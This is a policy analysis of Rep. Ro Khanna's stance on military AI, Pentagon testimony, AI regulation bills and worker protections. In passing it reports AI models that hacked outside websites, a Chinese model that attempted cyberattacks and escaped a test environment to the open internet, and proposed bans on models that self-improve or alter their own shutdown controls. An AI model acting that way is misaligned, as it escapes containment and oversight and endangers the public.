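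The questions were reasonable, since Michael's shares could have given him a reason to favor one supplier. In response, Michael gave a clear denial on the record that investigators could later check. But Khanna did not ask for the recusal document, so he relied on Michael's word. He finished in a little over three minutes, with House floor votes approaching, and asked nothing about what the Pentagon would do with AI models from xAI or any other company.

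The written version of his opening, *Ranking Member Khanna Opening Remarks*, helps explain the choice. Khanna (2026) wrote, "Technology moves faster than legislation," and said the public therefore needs to trust the officials in charge to be transparent and methodical. He left this passage out when he spoke, but his questions reflected the same view, that the integrity of the people running the programs matters more if the law can't keep up. It makes sense for Congress to check their integrity, although an honest official can still deploy a dangerous system.

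### Human control and the war in Iran

Stanley told the same hearing that the Maven Smart System had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war in Iran. Maven combines data from many sources and uses AI to help commanders find targets and plan strikes. "What once took days now takes seconds," he said. That is about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes. The pace shows why the quality of human review matters, although many teams work at once, so the average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a single decision.

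Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat who isn't on the subcommittee, asked about that review. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires them to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires rigorous testing, and an extra review by senior officials for weapons that operate without human supervision. Jacobs pointed out that the directive applies to individual weapon systems. Maven is used earlier, when it can influence which targets a commander sees, even if a person makes the final decision. She asked why the Pentagon had no equivalent policy for that stage.

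Stanley's reply was the fullest public case against special limits that Khanna's subcommittee heard that day. He said the military has robust rules on lethal force that are older than AI and make commanders responsible whatever tools they use. Decisions also vary with the operation and the place, which makes a single rule for AI hard to write. He argued that people and machines both make mistakes, so combining them should produce better decisions and fewer civilian casualties. Michael added that the Pentagon is still learning from Ukraine what AI can and can't do, and that its policies are "ever evolving".

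A law that required human approval of every engagement could make a defense against a drone swarm too slow to work, and Congress would need months or longer to correct the mistake. A badly written definition could also cover ordinary software, or miss a dangerous system that the drafters hadn't thought of. Martell argued in 2024 that officials should judge AI one use at a time, because the same technology can be reliable for one task and useless for another.

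Stanley offered no figures to show that Maven had reduced civilian deaths. He referred Jacobs to other offices for the policy on preventing them, though he said his staff consider the risk every day. Newsweek, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), reported that an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir, which makes Maven's software, said there was no evidence its product was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Existing rules make a commander responsible for such a strike, but they don't necessarily specify when the commander should distrust the software.

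Michael also declined to promise that Directive 3000.09 would stay as it is, though he said he wasn't involved in any change. A defense secretary can weaken such a policy without a vote, and that flexibility is useful to the Pentagon but worries its critics.

Khanna had finished his questions by then, and none of them concerned Maven, the directive or the war. His remark about drones and AI at the 2024 field hearing was the closest he had come in public to saying how much of the fighting should be left to machines.

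### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, had already refused to let the Pentagon use its systems for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued in March 2026. Meanwhile, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon with its own tools. Khanna and Paul Scharre, who has written two books on AI and autonomous weapons, were guests when the San Francisco radio station KQED discussed the dispute on March 10.

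The courts have since disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the main designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Pentagon has a fair point that a private supplier shouldn't be able to veto military operations. But if companies can't set limits by contract, the remaining limits have to come from the Pentagon or Congress.

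That made the terms of the new agreements for classified systems an obvious subject for the May hearing, where the official responsible for them appeared. Khanna asked the official about xAI.

### China and the AI Force

On September 19, 2026, President Trump promised to create an "AI Force" and said he would not let AI development slow down. He called the fear that a superintelligence could threaten human existence a hoax (CBS News, *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*, 2026). He compared the new body to the Space Force but gave few details about its mission, authority or place in the government (Graham, *Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would that actually look like?*, 2026). If he means a new branch of the military, Congress would have to create it, and a push for a separate cyber service has already narrowly failed in the Senate.

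Khanna discussed the AI Force on *Face the Nation* the next day. "Winning an AI war is like winning a nuclear war," he said, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), and he called the result catastrophic for civilization. He named two dangers, loss of control and misuse, and said Chinese companies had done nothing about either. He had written to DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese firms asking them to join American companies in slowing development until there were safeguards, but none had replied.

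Khanna's interviewer, Margaret Brennan, asked how he could seek cooperation from firms that American agencies accuse of copying American AI on an industrial scale. Khanna agreed that the firms were copying it, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. He took this as a reason to regulate American models, since some of their safeguards would spread with the copies. That is optimistic, because a developer can copy a model's abilities and then remove or ignore its restrictions.

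He also wanted an agreement with Xi Jinping. KYMA's *California congressman on potential AI misuse and AI Force* (2026) quotes him calling for international monitoring, with checks at data centers to tell whether a computer is training a model or running an existing one. He compared this to arms control and said the United States could not simply trust China.

Such checks might slow the development of more powerful models, but they would do much less to limit military use. A targeting system runs on a finished model, so an army could keep using it without breaking a limit on training. An agreement covering AI in war would need separate terms on weapons and targeting, which inspectors would probably find harder to verify than activity in a large data center.

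Khanna's emphasis in the interview had clearly changed since July 2023, when he opened by asking how America could keep its lead. The two positions can be compatible, since a country can equip its forces with today's AI while trying to slow the race to build something much more powerful. But the companies Khanna wants the Pentagon to buy from are often the ones in that race, and military contracts help fund it.

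### Limits in Congress

Other members have gone further toward specific rules for the military. Andy Kim's 2023 briefing amendment modestly addressed the problem that Michael's testimony later exposed. In June 2026, a month after Jacobs asked about targeting, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI Is Used for Targeting and Planning* (2026) reported on an effort to address the stage of decision-making that the directive does not cover.

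Khanna did not propose or endorse a rule of either kind in his questions at these hearings. Votes on the NDAA are a poor guide to a member's view of such rules, because each vote covers the whole bill, including ships and military pay. A sponsored amendment or a recorded vote on a particular limit would be much better evidence. The fiscal 2027 bill was still under negotiation in late November, so Congress had not settled which controls on military AI would become law.

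## Which AI laws and which protections for workers does Khanna want?

Khanna's most detailed plan for limiting AI is aimed at the companies that build it. In late September 2026 he told CNBC that he would introduce a Human Control Over AI Act because "there's actually a civilizational extinction risk." Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, had not seen the bill and relied on CNBC's report on a summary that Khanna had supplied. In early December no text, bill number or list of cosponsors was easy to find, so it is unclear whether Khanna has introduced it. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so he would then have to start again.

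Khanna's two leadership posts give him little power over such a bill. CITI deals with the Pentagon. The House China committee is a select committee, so it can investigate and recommend laws but can't send a bill to the House floor. A bill that licenses companies and creates new crimes would probably go to the commerce and judiciary committees.

### What the bill would do

The bill would ban AI models that recursively improve themselves, with each improved system doing the work of improving the next. It would also ban models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity.

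The agency would write safety rules for frontier models, the most capable models of their time, and license both their training and deployment. The training license matters because a model can do harm before its developer releases it. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked outside websites, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. A license for public release alone would not have covered those models.

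Independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report directly to the agency. The agency would set standards for isolated test environments, "air gaps" that keep a computer off the internet, and kill switches. It would also regulate the advanced chips that labs use.

Employees would face criminal penalties if they disabled safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, or knowingly deployed an unauthorized system. The first offense would need careful drafting, since safety researchers disable safeguards to find out what a model can do without them. Deploying a model that destroys civilian populations would become a crime against humanity, though a penalty imposed afterward is unlikely to prevent such an event.

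Companies would also need extensive liability insurance before they released a model. Insurers would then have a financial reason to inspect labs closely, but no insurer could cover the extinction risk that Khanna talks about. Finally, the bill would urge the president to discourage China and other rivals from building dangerous AI through targeted export controls and enforceable agreements, though Congress can't make a president reach a deal.

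Khanna said he drew on talks with AI safety nonprofits rather than on what AI executives wanted. He consulted Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests AI models, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research. Some in the industry also support government action. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

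### What the ban would stop

Stan's account doesn't define recursive self-improvement, and the effect of the ban depends on the definition. If AI already writes most of a lab's code, each model helps to build the next, even if people choose the research questions and approve each training run. Under a broad definition, this is recursive self-improvement, and the lab would have to stop using its models for AI research until the agency approved. It could still train new models if it had a license, but its engineers would have to write most of the code themselves.

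Under a narrow definition, the ban would cover only a system that runs the whole cycle without people, from choosing experiments to training its successor. The same lab could then stay within the law by having someone approve each step, even if that person approved thousands of changes a day without reading them.

A workable definition would probably have to fall somewhere in between, such as a limit on how much AI may speed up research. That is hard to measure, but not impossible. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Auditors inside the labs could produce such estimates regularly. A milder bipartisan bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring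 Act, would have the federal standards agency NIST track these abilities without banning anything.

The rule against a model changing its own controls is easier to apply because auditors can look for a specific event in the logs. But a lab can't be certain in advance that a model will never change its controls. The rule would make more sense as a duty to contain models and report failures than as a ban on building any model that might fail.

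### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a stricter bill a few days before Khanna's. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so.

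Khanna would ban AI self-improvement, while Sanders and Casar would ban AI above a certain level of ability. Under Khanna's bill, a company could in principle get permission to build a superintelligence. It might also build one through ordinary research by people, which the ban wouldn't cover, though the agency could still refuse a license. Sanders and Casar would rule out both routes.

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks some Republicans might support in the new Congress. Such a bill could be the most likely way for Khanna's central idea to become law, though perhaps without the licenses, auditors and insurance.

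### Work on the House China committee

On the House China committee, Khanna was already arguing for a stronger AI regulator. At a hearing on April 16, 2026, he asked whether the government should strengthen the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models in voluntary cooperation with companies. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, proposed funding it at $50 million to $100 million a year (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing*, 2026). Khanna then asked whether national security required "a strong, robust agency". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution endorsed "smart regulation" alongside innovation, which falls short of endorsing a licensing agency.

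Khanna (2026) wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on August 13 that CAISI had lost one leader after four days and another after three months. He complained that it had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He also asked about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI and its British counterpart had found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in tests, and in August the model escaped a test environment and reached the open internet.

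The Chinese companies that Khanna had asked to slow development did not answer by his September 22 deadline. He then wrote again to Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026). He asked whether they were building systems that could recursively improve themselves, when they expected to reach artificial general intelligence, and whether they could shut such systems down. He also asked how they tested models before release and whether they would accept independent inspections. In a separate letter, he asked the director of national intelligence to assess how well Xi Jinping and the Communist Party understood catastrophic AI risks. That assessment could be more useful than the letters to companies, since an agreement would depend on the Chinese government.

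The Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP announced that all eleven of them had urged Trump on September 23 to make AI a central topic of his next meeting with Xi. In early December they held a "shadow hearing", which a minority party can organize without the majority but which lacks the powers of an official hearing. At the hearing, Khanna repeated five principles for a treaty with China: a global pause on recursive self-improvement, a global pause on artificial general intelligence, mandatory kill switches, mandatory audits and robust verification. He defined artificial general intelligence as AI that exceeds human capabilities, so his treaty would be closer to the Sanders–Casar ban than his own bill is.

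Khanna conceded that a full treaty would not happen soon under Trump and proposed quick action in narrower areas, beginning with protecting the internet from AI-driven attacks. He said American models generally have better safeguards, while anyone can download Chinese ones (IANS, *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs*, 2026). The Kimi K3 tests support his concern about Chinese models, but the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that American safeguards fail too.

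### Objections to the bill

Critics have mostly written about the Sanders–Casar bill, but some of their points apply to Khanna's. That bill would outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research. Its sponsors say today's models already have that capacity, so Reason concluded that the bill would criminalize AI now in use. Khanna's bill would have the same problem if its definition were broad. He doesn't seem to have answered this criticism in public, and he can't answer it properly without publishing the bill's text.

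A ban might also give China time to catch up. Khanna's letter to Lutnick cited experts who thought China was only three to six months behind. Congress would probably need longer than that to set up an agency, and the ban would bind American labs in the meantime. But Chinese labs have advanced partly by training on the outputs of American models, so they would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly. Dmitri Alperovitch, chairman of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, another think tank, told the April hearing that AI researchers consistently gave this kind of training as one of two main reasons for China's progress.

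Khanna agrees that losing the AI race to China would be dangerous. In December he called it "an economic and national security nightmare" and said the United States couldn't regulate or tax AI if Chinese models became the default. He wants limits that bind both countries, but China has a reason to refuse a global pause because it would preserve the American lead. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, told Semafor that he wasn't sure China was "a trustworthy partner" and worried that talks could lead to theft of intellectual property. Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported some dialogue.

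Much also depends on the agency the bill relies on. Khanna compares AI to aviation and nuclear power, and told the Bucks County Beacon that "we can't have a voluntary regime." He is right that a company can easily avoid voluntary testing. But aviation regulators check planes for failures they understand well, and no comparable test exists for whether people will be able to control a new model. CAISI's trouble also shows how quickly an administration can weaken an office it dislikes. A licensing agency without a leader might leave the ban in place indefinitely, and one run by opponents of regulation might approve everything.

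Khanna opposes federal attempts to override state AI laws, because he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass meaningful rules soon and states can try out policies first, according to TBPN Digest's *Congressman Ro Khanna on AI job displacement, Epstein transparency* (2025). Also in 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge those laws and threatening to withhold broadband money from states that keep them.

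### What employers and government would owe workers

*AI for the People* (Khanna, 2026) sets out seven principles that focus much more on jobs and wealth than on loss of control over AI. Under these principles, every large company would have to bargain with its workers. Unions and elected representatives would help displaced employees move into new roles and share in the gains through higher wages, profit sharing or shorter working weeks. Khanna has also called for workers to have better representation on AI companies' boards and a say when employers introduce AI tools, according to FedScoop's *Rep. Ro Khanna wants AI wealth to be redistributed*.

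The most concrete protection is for the country's 3.6 million truck drivers. Khanna wants a human driver to remain in charge of a self-driving truck, as a pilot does in a plane. In December 2025 he supported a five-year transition, but the April 2026 article gives no end date. He accepts that self-driving trucks improve safety and efficiency. Companies would save much less by automating if they still had to pay a driver, so the requirement would protect jobs but also delay some of those benefits.

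Khanna wants wealthy people and businesses to pay for the wider program. He says his proposed federal taxes would raise $4.7 trillion from billionaires and $2 trillion from corporations. He also supports a one-time 5 percent tax on California billionaires, with exemptions for voting shares and assets that are hard to sell. Businesses that replace workers with AI would pay a "token tax", presumably based on the small units of text that AI models process. Every American would get an annual payment for the data they generate.

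He also wants to change a tax system that he thinks favors machines over workers. He cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that companies typically pay 5 percent or less in tax on digital tools and as much as 30 percent when they hire people. This gap is a good argument for taxing the two more equally, but cutting payroll taxes would require other funding for Social Security and Medicare.

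The government would use some of the revenue to hire people through Khanna's proposed Future Workforce Administration, for jobs in science, clean energy, teaching, childcare and eldercare. Geanous's *In steel country, Silicon Valley's Ro Khanna pitches AI safeguards* reports a target of one million hires. Khanna's model is the New Deal's Works Progress Administration, which employed more than three million people at its peak, when the US population was much smaller. He also wants 1,000 new trade schools and technical institutes and, according to New India Abroad, a National Industrial Bank to finance industries such as semiconductors.

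Khanna wants data center owners to pay their full electricity costs and support local schools and startups, but he doesn't back Sanders's proposed moratorium on building data centers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Silicon Valley Progressive Democrat Calls for ‘New Social Contract’ for AI* (2026).

### Predicted job losses and the evidence

In his article, Khanna repeats a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in five years. In a February 2026 interview (Grabien, *Rep. Khanna Calls for AI ‘Federal Jobs Program’*), he cited a Stanford study as showing that young people had a 16 percent lower chance of getting jobs exposed to AI. But Fortune (2026) reported that youth unemployment had fallen to 7.6 percent in April from a peak of 9.2 percent the year before.

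Both can be true if young people who can't get those jobs take other work or stop looking, because neither group counts as unemployed. The figures support helping young workers in particular occupations more than they support the claim that mass unemployment has begun. Today's unemployment rate can't show whether Amodei's prediction is right, because the prediction is about the next few years.

If the large losses come, a million public jobs wouldn't be enough. They would cover only about 28 percent of the 3.6 million truck drivers alone. Cost is less of an obstacle if the taxes work. At an assumed $80,000 each in pay and benefits, a million workers would cost $80 billion a year, while the taxes would raise an average of $470 billion a year ($4.7 trillion over ten years). But Khanna wants to spend the money on other needs too, and billionaires would have a strong reason to move or undervalue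 their assets.

Economists don't appear to have published a detailed assessment of the whole plan. The token tax would be hard to administer because officials would have to decide which businesses had displaced labor, and a firm that stops hiring graduates is harder to identify than one that lays people off. A company could also cut its tax by using a model that does the same work with fewer tokens, without keeping any more employees.

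According to Fortune, Khanna wants the jobs program to give young people professional skills as entry-level openings disappear. This works if they need a temporary substitute for a first job, but if AI later does more senior work too, the program would be training them for careers that no longer exist.

### How Khanna's emphasis has changed

In 2023 Khanna asked his subcommittee's witnesses mainly about competition with China, but he was already worried about workers. That August he spoke to striking writers and actors on a picket line in New York. By September 2025 he was complaining that "we have no regulation" and asking for "basic safety regulations", though he was still optimistic about AI in medicine and education, according to Axios' *4 spicy quotes from Rep. Ro Khanna on the rise of AI* (2025).

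In April 2026 Khanna called himself "an AI democratist", as opposed to an accelerationist or a doomer. He listed regulating advanced models last among his seven principles and wrote that "the point is not to slow innovation." Five months later he was asking companies to slow down and planning to ban one of the main ways they could work faster.

The July hacking disclosures and the *Pacing the Frontier* statement came between those two positions, and either could have changed his mind. He also had a political reason to speak up. Geanous describes him as a potential presidential contender for 2028, and several other possible candidates released AI plans that September.
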